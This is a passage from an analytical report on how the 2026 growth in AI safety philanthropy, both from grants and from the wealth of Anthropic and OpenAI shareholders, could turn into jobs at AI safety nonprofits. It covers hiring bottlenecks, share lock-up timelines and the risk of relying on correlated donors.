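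| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10M to start | New in September 2026 | Up to 30 visiting mathematicians | No figure |
| Kairos | $50M for two years | 3 in January 2026 | 12 at the announcement, 18 planned by year end | 10 at the announcement |

Resolution, which works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), grew to nearly 30 people within about two months of its launch, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It did this largely by hiring people who already worked in the field. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit that then merged into Resolution. Some of the jobs these people left may be refilled, but the early growth created far fewer than 30 openings for outsiders.

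Resolution should advertise more vacancies. At its launch, it aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. An advertisement from about July on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* described it as growing to more than 60 staff in six months, but an AI system wrote the board's summary, so the launch plan is better evidence. Either plan involves dozens of hires, few of them beginners, because Resolution doesn't intend to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. It has acknowledged that this policy may reduce opportunities for beginners, and that competing for experienced researchers may worsen the shortage of them.

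Coefficient Giving promised Resolution a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. If Resolution can't find enough good people or use enough computing, the funder can presumably spend that money elsewhere. This seems a sensible way to fund a new group with no record of growing, because it is hard to judge how much more money such a group can use. Resolution originally set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, so the base alone falls within that range.

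Redwood Research will have about $35 million a year, twelve times what it spent in 2024. In late November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* listed five open roles. Two of them were for an IT systems administrator and a people operations lead, whom a group mainly needs when it expects a larger staff. The two researcher roles with published salaries paid $350,000 to $850,000. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety advertised a research scientist job that spring at $170,000 to $220,000, according to the *Opportunities Board*.

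Salaries as high as Redwood's greatly reduce the number of jobs a grant can support. If pay still made up about 40 percent of Redwood's spending, as it did in 2022, that would be $14 million a year, enough for about 23 researchers at the middle of its advertised salary range or about 72 at the middle of the Center for AI Safety's. Redwood evidently thinks the higher salaries are worth it, and they may well be if the alternative is losing its best candidates to AI companies. Dividing $70 million by an ordinary nonprofit salary would greatly overestimate the number of openings.

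Epoch AI was raising more money than it spent even before its large grant. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million, spent about $5 million, and had 21 full-time staff. The April 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists 23 people, so the organization had grown by about two people despite the surplus.

Job advertisements don't show a surge either. An older recruitment post from Epoch AI listed five roles when the group had a little over $4 million in annual expenses. In early December 2026, about two months after the $22.7 million grant arrived, Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* listed four. The grant may still have created jobs. One of the four advertisements is for "researchers and senior researchers" in the plural, so it could fill several posts, and Epoch AI may have filled others in the autumn. Two months is also little more than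 the length of one hiring round. Counting advertisements on a single day is therefore a poor way to measure growth.

The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute pays mainly for visitors. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Thirty people do about as much work in a semester as 10 to 15 people do in a year, and most of the visitors presumably have university jobs to return to. The grant may create only a few permanent posts, probably in administration. It could still help AI safety employers, many of which lack experienced researchers, if some of the visitors stay in the field.

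At Kairos, too, most of the money will go to non-staff costs. Kairos offers base salaries of $105,000 to $195,000 for most of its open roles, and up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. Even at $300,000 a year each, all-in, its planned 18 employees would cost $10.8 million over two years, or 22 percent of the grant. Kairos also supports student groups, runs workshops, is starting an incubator for new projects, and expects its research training program, SPAR, to take well over 500 people in its latest round. These activities help people enter the field but create few jobs at Kairos. Filling all ten advertised roles would bring the staff to 22, rather than the planned 18, so Kairos apparently didn't expect to fill every one by the end of the year.

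### What slows growth after the money arrives

Recruiting takes a lot of staff time. If a group wants to hire 40 people, and each hire takes 60 hours of reading applications, marking work tests and interviewing, the total is 2,400 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year. Researchers and managers have to do much of this work because they can judge the candidates best, so a group that hires quickly gets less research done in the meantime.

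Some groups have found that they need recruiters before they can hire anyone else. 80,000 Hours had grown to 50 staff by May 2026, but wrote in *Recruiting Associate / Specialist* that its recruiting team couldn't support all the hiring it wanted to do. That month it also announced a $1,000 reward for referring a successful candidate it didn't already know about. MATS advertised its first dedicated recruiting post in *Recruiting Lead* and expected very rapid growth for several years. A large grant may therefore pay first for jobs in recruitment and operations, with research posts following some months later.

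Managers are harder to add quickly. Kairos grew from 3 to 12 people in less than a year, so at least three-quarters of its staff were new, and the few who had been there longer had to train them. Resolution hopes to avoid this problem by giving a handful of research directors their own teams and substantial freedom over hiring. Several teams can then recruit at once without waiting for the head of the organization. But each new team needs a director, and experienced research leads are scarce. In August, Resolution was still looking for a chief operating officer, ideally someone who had already managed this kind of growth.

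Office space seems to matter less, though there is little public evidence. Resolution wants a large in-person presence in Berkeley and secured an office within its first couple of months. Kairos mostly works remotely and brings everyone together three times a year, so it can add staff without renting more office space.

Computing and salaries are paid for from the same budget. Resolution wants to automate much of its research, and plans to buy large amounts of AI model use as well as processors for its own experiments. As it grows, it expects to need more computing, more people, or both. A group like this might once have spent an extra $1 million on five junior researchers, but may now get more work done by spending it on AI agents. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, so some of the growth in funding was meant for computing rather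 than hiring.

Salaries at AI companies affect both how many people a group can attract and how many it can afford. According to Berger's letter, some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. Coefficient Giving was considering higher pay for its own staff and expected to help other AI safety organizations raise theirs. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Raises for existing staff can use up a lot of new money. If a group of 20 raises each person's salary by $50,000, it spends another $1 million a year, enough to fund five new jobs at $200,000 each.

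### From one grant to a number of jobs

Based on its published spending and staff numbers, Epoch AI spent about $238,000 per full-time employee in 2025, including all costs. At that rate, its 2026 grant of $22.7 million would support about 95 people for a year. But it plans only to triple its capacity, which would mean roughly 65 people if capacity means staff.

The table below shows how the difference could arise if 20 percent of the money goes to computing, 15 percent goes to overhead such as offices and accounting, and each employee costs $230,000 in pay, benefits and payroll taxes. These figures are illustrative guesses, chosen to reflect higher salaries and more computing than in 2025, and the table excludes Epoch AI's other income. For comparison, the first column shows a budget only twice what Epoch AI spent in 2025.

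| | Twice the 2025 budget | First payment of the new grant |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the year | $10.0M | $22.7M |
| Computing | −$2.0M | −$4.5M |
| Overhead | −$1.5M | −$3.4M |
| Left for staff | $6.5M | $14.8M |
| People it can employ | 28 | 64 |
| New posts beyond the existing 23 | 5 | 41 |

Doubling the budget would add only five posts, compared with 19 if costs per person had stayed at 2025 levels. Higher pay for the 23 existing staff and more computing would use up most of the increase.

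The actual payment is 2.3 times as large as the doubled budget but funds eight times as many new posts. Once a budget covers existing staff, the rest can go to new hires, so openings can grow much faster than funding. The number of new posts depends heavily on pay. At $300,000 per person, the payment would fund 26 instead of 41. Epoch AI would also fill the posts over many months, so the job advertisements might never look like a sudden wave.

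### Uneven growth and other donors

Some groups grew little during the expansion or cut back part of their work. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. According to its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, staff departures in 2024 and 2025 significantly affected its community building, and it kept only the essential parts of that work going during a change of leadership. For 2026 it planned to add one to three researchers to its experimental work. Its main difficulty seems to have been staffing, which a larger grant might not have solved quickly.

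Rethink Priorities may have become smaller. Its core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 is well below the $11.4 million it expected to spend in 2023, though the core budget may leave out projects that the earlier figure included. Because much of its work is outside AI, it would have benefited less from the AI boom than Redwood or Epoch AI.

Groups that ran out of money are the hardest to find in the public record. A group that closes takes down its job page and stops publishing annual reviews, while a group with a large grant has good reason to announce it. The record therefore probably makes the expansion look more even than it was. Coefficient Giving's commitments could double in a year while an organization below its funding bar lost its only grant and dismissed everyone, and neither the funder's totals nor the job boards would show those layoffs.

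Other donors paid for some of the growth. UK AISI started the Alignment Project, a research funding program, in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the fund later grew to £27 million. Its backers include government bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. If all £27 million went to the first 60 grantees, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. That could pay a small team for a year or two but is too little to build a large organization. The program can therefore spread jobs over many more places than one grant to Resolution does.

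FAR.AI has combined money from several sizable funders, but Epoch AI's smaller donors add little to its funding from Coefficient Giving. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch AI $451,000, enough for about two employees at Epoch AI's 2025 cost per person. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI 50 times as much that month.

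## Wealth in AI company shares and when it can be spent

People who work at AI companies may soon be the largest donors to AI safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. That is roughly ten times Moskovitz's estimated wealth in early 2026. But nonprofits can't pay salaries with pledges, and the owners can't yet sell most of these shares.

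### What the listing made available

Anthropic-linked giving, including shares from employees and the company, could reach nearly $250 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The table uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The employee and match figures are TechCrunch estimates, rescaled here from $95 a share to $83.

| Source of the shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients | When most of it could move |
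|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112B | Each co-founder | By November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Company match for employees' gifts | $46B | Presumably the employee | After the employee gives |
| Employees' own pledges | $20B | Each employee | Spring 2027 |

The value of the co-founders' pledge rose more than fivefold in ten months. Forbes estimates quoted in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) imply about $21 billion in January. Transformer put it at $38 billion in March. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The $112 billion figure can be checked against the number of shares pledged. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, according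 to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so 80 percent of the seven holdings is about 1.34 billion shares.

By November 24 the share price had fallen to $81.91. That small drop reduced the pledge's value by about $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has ever committed to AI safety in a year. The pledge isn't legally binding. Anthropic describes such pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing with the US stock market regulator, and the co-founders haven't decided the amounts, dates or recipients.

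The co-founders already have some cash. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing for $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together they raised almost $2 billion before tax by selling less than 2 percent of their shares. If they gave away 80 percent of that, they could make about $1.6 billion in grants without waiting for permission to sell more shares. Their first gifts may be unrelated to AI safety, though. The US Treasury secretary has said at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children.

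Founders of technology companies often keep their shares because selling them would mean losing control. Anthropic's co-founders have less reason to worry about this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A company that the seven co-founders own together holds this share, so they could give away their ordinary shares and still control most shareholder votes.

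Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, equal to 5 percent of the company at the end of June. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half, which would first happen at a share price of about $124.50. But the Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Unlike a US private foundation, it therefore has no duty to pay out a minimum amount each year.

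It is also unclear whether the Fund will support AI safety nonprofits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It lists safety research among Anthropic's in-house work. AI safety nonprofits might still get grants from the Fund, but they have no basis yet for including one in their budgets.

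### How the employee match works

When employees pledge shares to charity, Anthropic adds shares of its own. It adds three for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. At times it has limited the one-for-one match to 25 percent of an employee's equity grant.

Suppose two employees each give 10,000 shares at $83. With the match, the longer-serving employee's gift becomes 40,000 shares worth $3.32 million, and the newer employee's becomes 20,000 shares worth $1.66 million. If a job costs $400,000 a year in total, the first gift could pay for about eight jobs for a year and the second about four.

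TechCrunch's estimates imply that Anthropic will add an average of 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares must come from people on the older terms. That may favor AI safety, since people who joined Anthropic when it was small were probably more likely to have come for its safety aims. Nobody has published figures on which causes they plan to support.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part. Their pledges and the match average roughly $25 million per participant at the listing price, which is about two years of the Long-Term Future Fund's spending at its 2023 rate. Individual amounts probably vary widely, because early employees received shares when they were worth far less. Some of the money may also belong to former employees.

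The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no votes. They generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity should have no special difficulty selling them.

### From a share to a salary

An employee must first earn shares by staying at the company for an agreed time, which is called vesting. Someone who leaves early usually loses any unvested shares and can't use them to fund a planned gift.

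After a company lists its shares, a lock-up period prevents insiders from selling or giving away most of their shares. For most Anthropic holders, it lasts up to 180 days, until May 17, 2027, but it could end sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares may become available after about 180 days.

The lock-up ends in stages. Up to 315 million shares held by current and former staff, and by directors other than the co-founders, became available on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $83 each, they were worth $26 billion. Another 1.3 billion shares become available in four steps between December 15 and February 2, and 1.7 billion more after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Investors presumably own some of these. Many employees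 can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Employees who are allowed to sell their shares may choose to keep them. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find enough sellers. Many staff thought the company was worth more than its market valuation. A donor who expects the price to double may wait to give twice as much later. Waiting makes sense for a cause that isn't urgent, but less sense for a donor who thinks the next few years will decide whether AI goes well.

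US donors who give shares directly usually avoid tax on the shares' rise in value. Many will put them in a donor-advised fund, which can sell the shares and hold the proceeds until the donor recommends a grant. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy.

A lock-up has an end date, but a donor-advised fund has no annual payout requirement. The donor generally gets the tax deduction when the shares go in, so granting the money quickly brings no further tax benefit. The sum pledged can therefore differ from what charities have received. In November, for example, Anthropic itself pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first grants, to a food bank and three other recipients, came to $500,000, or 1 percent of the total. That isn't especially slow, since the money is meant to last through 2027.

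Donors may also choose other causes. The Information reports that animal welfare groups are among those preparing for gifts from AI company employees. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing has influenced many technology donors, sees the new wealth as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. Some of the money will go to politics, where it may affect AI safety without creating jobs at AI safety nonprofits.

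Anthropic's recent corporate commitments are a rough guide to how thinly the money might be spread across causes. Besides the $50 million for the Bay Area, the company has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, and $150 million for a program that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the $40 million, about 9 percent of the $440 million total, clearly concerns AI safety, and it is policy spending. Employees may choose very differently, since they don't have to consider the company's business.

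After a donor chooses AI safety, the grant investigation and hiring round together take four to six months for an ordinary grant to a US nonprofit. If an employee can first sell shares on May 17, 2027 and the investigation starts that day, the first new salary begins between mid-September and mid-November. A donor who finishes the investigation during the lock-up could bring that forward to about August. If a co-founder can first sell shares in November 2027 and the investigation starts then, the first new salary begins in spring 2028.

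### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's money is in one respect closer to being spent. A nonprofit already owns the shares, so the money doesn't depend on a founder keeping a promise or an employee staying long enough to vest. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, or almost twice the value of the Anthropic co-founders' pledge.

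AI safety groups have so far received little of this wealth, and as of November 2026 the Foundation had not named the recipients of its first AI resilience grants. The $250 million that Manifund estimates for the year would be only about 0.1 percent of the Foundation's stake. AI resilience may also include work that few AI safety nonprofits do.

The Foundation's longer-term plans are larger but no more specific. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it pledged an initial $25 billion from the Foundation for health and AI resilience. OpenAI named no grantees and didn't say how much each area would get or by when.

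If the Foundation gave away 1 percent of its stake each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety nonprofits, they would receive about $220 million a year, enough to support 550 jobs at $400,000 each. The Foundation could reach that level without new wealth or a higher share price, but it would have to turn some of its stake into cash and find suitable grantees. It could also choose to spend everything on health. Because one institution makes these decisions, its grants could arrive much more suddenly than those of thousands of employees acting separately.

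### How many jobs the co-founders' pledge could support

Nobody knows how much of the Anthropic co-founders' money will go to AI safety. If they gave away half of the $112 billion over ten years, they would give $5.6 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, enough to support 1,400 jobs for the ten years at an all-in cost of $400,000 per job a year.

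On these assumptions, the pledge could nearly double the field, which has 1,400 full-time workers by a rough count. The assumed cost per job is higher than the $238,000 Epoch AI spent per employee in 2025, to allow for rising salaries and more computing.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are guesses, except for the two pledge values, which correspond to Anthropic's last private share price and its first public trade at $111.50.

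| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Jobs supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pledge | $112B | $80B to $150B | 1,000 to 1,875 |
| Share actually given | 50% | 10% to 100% | 280 to 2,800 |
| Years over which it is given | 10 | 30 to 5 | 470 to 2,800 |
| Share that goes to AI safety | 10% | 2% to 30% | 280 to 4,200 |
| Yearly cost per job | $400,000 | $800,000 to $250,000 | 700 to 2,240 |

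Doubling the pledge has the same effect as doubling the share that goes to AI safety. The assumptions matter to different degrees only because some are more uncertain than others. The share for AI safety matters most here, since its high case supports 15 times as many jobs as its low case. The share actually given comes next, with a factor of ten. The share price gets most of the press attention, but across this range it changes the result by less than a factor of two. (A collapse in AI share prices would matter much more.)

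Unlike the other assumptions, the number of years over which the money is given doesn't change the total amount of work it pays for, which is 14,000 years. Giving it over 30 years instead of five supports a sixth as many jobs at a time, but each lasts six times as long. The difference would still matter a lot to someone who expects transformative AI within a decade, because most of the work in the slower case would come after that.

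The pledge supports about seven jobs if all five assumptions turn out low and 36,000 if they all turn out high. The figure of 1,400 is therefore too uncertain for a nonprofit director to use as a forecast.

The estimate also leaves out employees' pledges and the company match, which are worth about $66 billion at the listing price and would fund 825 more jobs under the same assumptions. Employees could easily matter more to AI safety than the co-founders do, since they can give sooner. If 30 percent of the employee pledges and match went to AI safety, it would support almost 2,500 jobs.

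Other donors might respond by giving less to AI safety. If Anthropic's employees funded most of the strong AI safety groups, Coefficient Giving could lower its funding bar for AI safety or move some money to other causes. If it moved money, the employees' donations would partly replace its grants, and the field would gain fewer jobs than those donations could pay for.

Donors would also need people to investigate the grants. By Hazell's rough count, granting $560 million a year would require another 17 to 33 full-time grantmakers, which would increase the field's early 2026 total by more than half. Simpler grants would require fewer, but donors who want careful vetting may have to wait until a grantmaker is available.

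### How fast the money might come

In the best-known forecast, a May 2026 blog post, Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of leading US AI companies, including Anthropic, could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. This would be about 6 percent of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, it could support 9,250 jobs at $400,000 a year each.

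The estimate covers intended giving, however, and Pollard calls it napkin math. He quotes several people who doubt how much will be given, or how soon. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warned that giving money away is hard and doesn't happen automatically. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have actually given away their fortunes.

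Many technology billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth, but critics point out that most signers haven't yet followed through. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's co-founders to keep their promises eventually. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy center at the University of Pennsylvania, said that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have had little time to learn what other communities need.

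Moskovitz and Tuna are a useful comparison because they started early and hired professional staff. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, or roughly $670 million a year, some of it from other donors. Anthropic's co-founders would have to give more than eight times as fast to distribute half of their pledge in ten years. Ten years therefore looks optimistic, even though Coefficient Giving's average includes its small early years and it is growing quickly.

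Other factors may make this group faster. Soskis thinks a sense of AI's danger and promise should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, says people working in AI are already giving, although Daffy benefits when they open accounts. Anthropic's employees can also give through organizations that already know the field, whereas Good Ventures had to build most of that expertise itself. Coefficient Giving seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview and Astralis offer similar help.

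Employees will probably give faster than the co-founders because their lock-up ends sooner and their sums are small enough to hand to an existing fund. A co-founder with $16 billion to give away may want to build a foundation first, which could take years. Gifts from either group shouldn't carry the legal risk that followed FTX's grants, because the donors earned their shares at a company with a real product.

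Expected money can affect spending before it arrives. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more future funding for global health. Berger said that month that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster in response to AI wealth. In 2022, it raised its bar for grants when it could no longer expect money from FTX. Some of the AI safety jobs that opened in 2026 may exist partly because funders expected money from Anthropic's shares, even if no shareholder has paid for those jobs.

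Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. It isn't public how many shares the nonprofit received or when it will spend the proceeds.

### Which jobs would probably come first

No source shows which jobs this money will create, so the predictions here are inferred from how grants work. The first jobs will probably be at organizations that advise donors and choose grants. These organizations need staff before the shares can be sold, and new donors can't easily give large sums without their help. Astralis and Longview were both recruiting in 2026 while planning much larger budgets. These jobs are few, and most require good judgment about AI safety research or policy, so they may draw experienced people away from the nonprofits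 that the new donors want to fund.

Established nonprofits would probably come next. A busy employee with $2 million to give will find it easier to support a group that Coefficient Giving has vetted than to start one. Transformer expected that groups that test AI models, research alignment or design practical governance rules would be well placed to receive donations, because their work fits how Anthropic approaches safety. Some may refuse the money to protect their independence. Those that accept it would first need recruiters and operations staff, as other fast-growing groups have, and then senior researchers who can supervise others.

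Jobs for beginners would probably take longer to appear, unless many employees choose to make small grants. A few hundred donors giving $50,000 each to individuals could support many first research projects within months, much as the FTX Future Fund's regrantors did in 2022. Such grants usually last less than a year, so recipients would soon be looking for jobs at the same established groups.

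## Reliance on a few donors and the case for hiring early

AI safety funding has been concentrated for years, with most of it coming from one or two donors. Gifts from people who own shares in AI companies would make it less concentrated, but they could also make it more correlated, meaning that more of it would come from donors whose wealth rises and falls together.

### How much one funder matters

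Counting a group's funders is a poor way to measure concentration, because most of them may be small. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, suggests asking whether another funder could take over as a group's majority funder if the main one left. (Lewars runs an advisory service for large donors and manages a fund, so he would benefit if donors spread their money around, as he acknowledges.)

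Redwood Research would probably fail this test. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and has since promised it about $35 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to use more than a quarter of what it expected to give in 2026 to cover half of that annual amount.

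When a group depends this much on one funder, a single grantmaker's uncertain judgment can determine whether it survives. The dependence also affects which jobs a group proposes. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea.

Coefficient Giving mostly agrees that this is a problem. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Each $1 they raise elsewhere can therefore unlock about $1 from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

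A limit like this makes the other donors more important than their share of the budget suggests. Suppose a group takes at most half its money from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million elsewhere. Its budget can reach $4 million, enough for 20 people at $200,000 each. If it loses $1 million of the outside money, it must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures, and so cut ten jobs instead of five. In practice, most directors would probably break the rule rather than lay off ten people.

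Having more large funders also has drawbacks. New foundations would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, and two funders might pay for the same work without realizing it. In AI safety, a bigger worry is that one overoptimistic funder could back a harmful project that every other funder had rejected. Lewars replies that there would be fewer than 15 large funders and they could share information. This reasonably addresses the worry about harmful projects, but funders who share a lot of information may also drop the same group at the same time, which is what a director with several funders was trying to avoid.

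### Why ten donors may protect a payroll like three

Lewars's main candidates to match Good Ventures are Anthropic's co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation. They would decide separately, so a group that one rejected could try another. But most of their wealth is in shares of two AI companies, so a fall in AI share prices could reduce all their giving at once.

Suppose a group receives $400,000 a year from each of ten donors, and each donor has a 20 percent chance of stopping next year. The group's expected loss is $800,000 whether or not the donors have anything in common, but the risk of a very large loss depends on how likely they are to stop together.

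| Who provides the $4 million | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One donor | 20% | 20% |
| Ten unrelated donors | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| Ten donors who all hold AI shares | 10% | 7% |

The last row assumes a 10 percent chance of a crash in AI shares. Each donor has an 80 percent chance of stopping if there is a crash and a 13.3 percent chance if there isn't, so the overall risk per donor is still 20 percent. The group would lose at least 80 percent of its income about once in 13,000 years if its donors were unrelated, but about once in 15 years if they were the AI shareholders.

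These assumptions imply a correlation of 0.25 between any two of the shareholders. If n donors give equal amounts and each pair has correlation ρ, their total giving is as steady as that of this many unrelated donors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten shareholders are therefore equivalent to about 3.1 unrelated donors. A hundred would be equivalent to 3.9, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than four. Adding a donor whose wealth is unrelated to AI to the original ten would raise the figure from 3.1 to 3.6, while adding another shareholder would barely change it.

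The numbers are invented, and the real correlation could be lower. A fall in wealth doesn't always stop someone from giving. If a co-founder's $16 billion of pledged shares lost 80 percent of their value, $3.2 billion would remain. Money in a donor-advised fund is safer still if the fund has sold the donated shares and kept the proceeds in cash. A director could ask a donor whether the money is still in shares.

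Donors can run into financial trouble at the same time even if they don't own the same shares. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund collapsed and Open Philanthropy's assets roughly halved.

TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when the case for checking them was getting stronger. Whether the case would be stronger depends on why the shares fell. A serious accident could easily both lower share prices and strengthen the case, but if AI progress had stalled, there might be less to check. Either way, the nonprofits would have less money to pay staff.

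### The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave up

Some of the wealth behind today's largest funder is already in Anthropic shares. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, valued the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit at $500 million and reported that the returns would be reinvested. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the same stake was worth billions by the time of the listing.

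The two values are compatible. Anthropic's valuation rose almost fourfold between February 2026 and its listing in November, so a stake worth only $500 million in February would have been worth almost $2 billion at the listing, ignoring any sales or dilution. Coacci's figure dates from at least three months before February, so the true value is probably higher.

The nonprofit is undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether it plans to fund AI safety, and employers can't count on it for salaries.

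The stake is also a fairly small part of the couple's resources. Coacci put their personal fortune at about $10 billion and the money they had placed in Good Ventures at another $10 billion, so a $2 billion stake would be about a tenth of the total. A fall in Meta's share price could matter more to Coefficient Giving's grantees than a fall in Anthropic's. Meta also develops AI, so the two could easily fall together.

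### The argument for hiring before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to grow now, partly so that they can make good use of new donors' money later. It expects philanthropic funding to increase but is unsure how much or when. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving considers money today worth more than money in two years. It also thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, which would make work done now especially valuable even if no new donors appeared.

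Some individual donors reason the same way. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, argued in late 2025 that a donation to a charity this year is worth more if a lot of money will reach that charity next year. A gift of $200,000 adds 10 percent to a budget of $2 million but only 1 percent to a budget of $20 million.

The case for hiring early depends on four claims: more money is likely to come, organizations can't grow quickly once it does, an organization can keep its early hires if the money is late, and faster hiring won't lower the quality of its staff.

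There is good evidence that more money is coming, but nobody knows how much. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how large it might become, because the potential donors at Anthropic are separate individuals. Nan Ransohoff's forecast of $37 billion a year assumes that donors will give away 10 percent of $370 billion annually. If valuations halved and donors gave 5 percent, they would give about $9 billion a year. Ransohoff thinks the annual total could also approach $100 billion.

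The best reply is that a small employer doesn't need the forecast to be right. Five hires at $200,000 each cost $1 million a year, a small sum for many of the dozens of other funders that Coefficient Giving advises. One group could raise that much, but all of them might not be able to at once. Doubling the whole field would cost roughly another $560 million a year, and the employers would be asking the same donors for it.

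The claim about time is stronger. Lewars doubts that any large organization can more than double in a year. A group of 20 people that can double each year could have 80 people in two years if it starts now, or 40 if it waits a year. But Lewars was writing about large grantmakers, and small groups can sometimes grow faster, as Kairos did.

Some preparation doesn't require many new staff either. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months looking for what would slow its growth. Pollard reports that it then secured investment for a supply chain that could provide many more phones. An AI safety group could design work tests and set up payroll systems before it has the money for more researchers. But somebody has to do that work, and many groups lack an experienced operations lead or recruiter, so the case for hiring early is strongest for these few jobs.

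Keeping early hires is harder. Suppose a group of 20 has $8 million, enough for 24 months at $200,000 per person per year, and expects a large donation in a year. Its money will last 16 months if it hires ten more people now, or almost 22 months if it hires two. If the donation arrives in month 20 instead of month 12, a group that hired ten people will have run out of money four months before it arrives.

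Some grantees can handle a temporary increase in funding better than others. According to TNW, Coefficient Giving described its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities as a one-off surge. A charity can buy extra bed nets for a year and then buy fewer, but a research group that spends such a surge on permanent staff will have to dismiss some of them. Coefficient Giving would presumably reply that it has promised several years of funding to groups it wants to grow quickly, such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI. That is a good reply for those groups, but it doesn't help a group whose director is relying on general optimism about Anthropic donors.

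The quality of hires could suffer because many employers want the same few experienced people. Coefficient Giving doesn't think every organization should grow, and a careful employer can leave a job empty if nobody meets its standard. But that employer will then grow more slowly and have fewer people ready when the money comes, so hiring early may bring less growth than the argument for it suggests.

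### What happened after a research budget doubled

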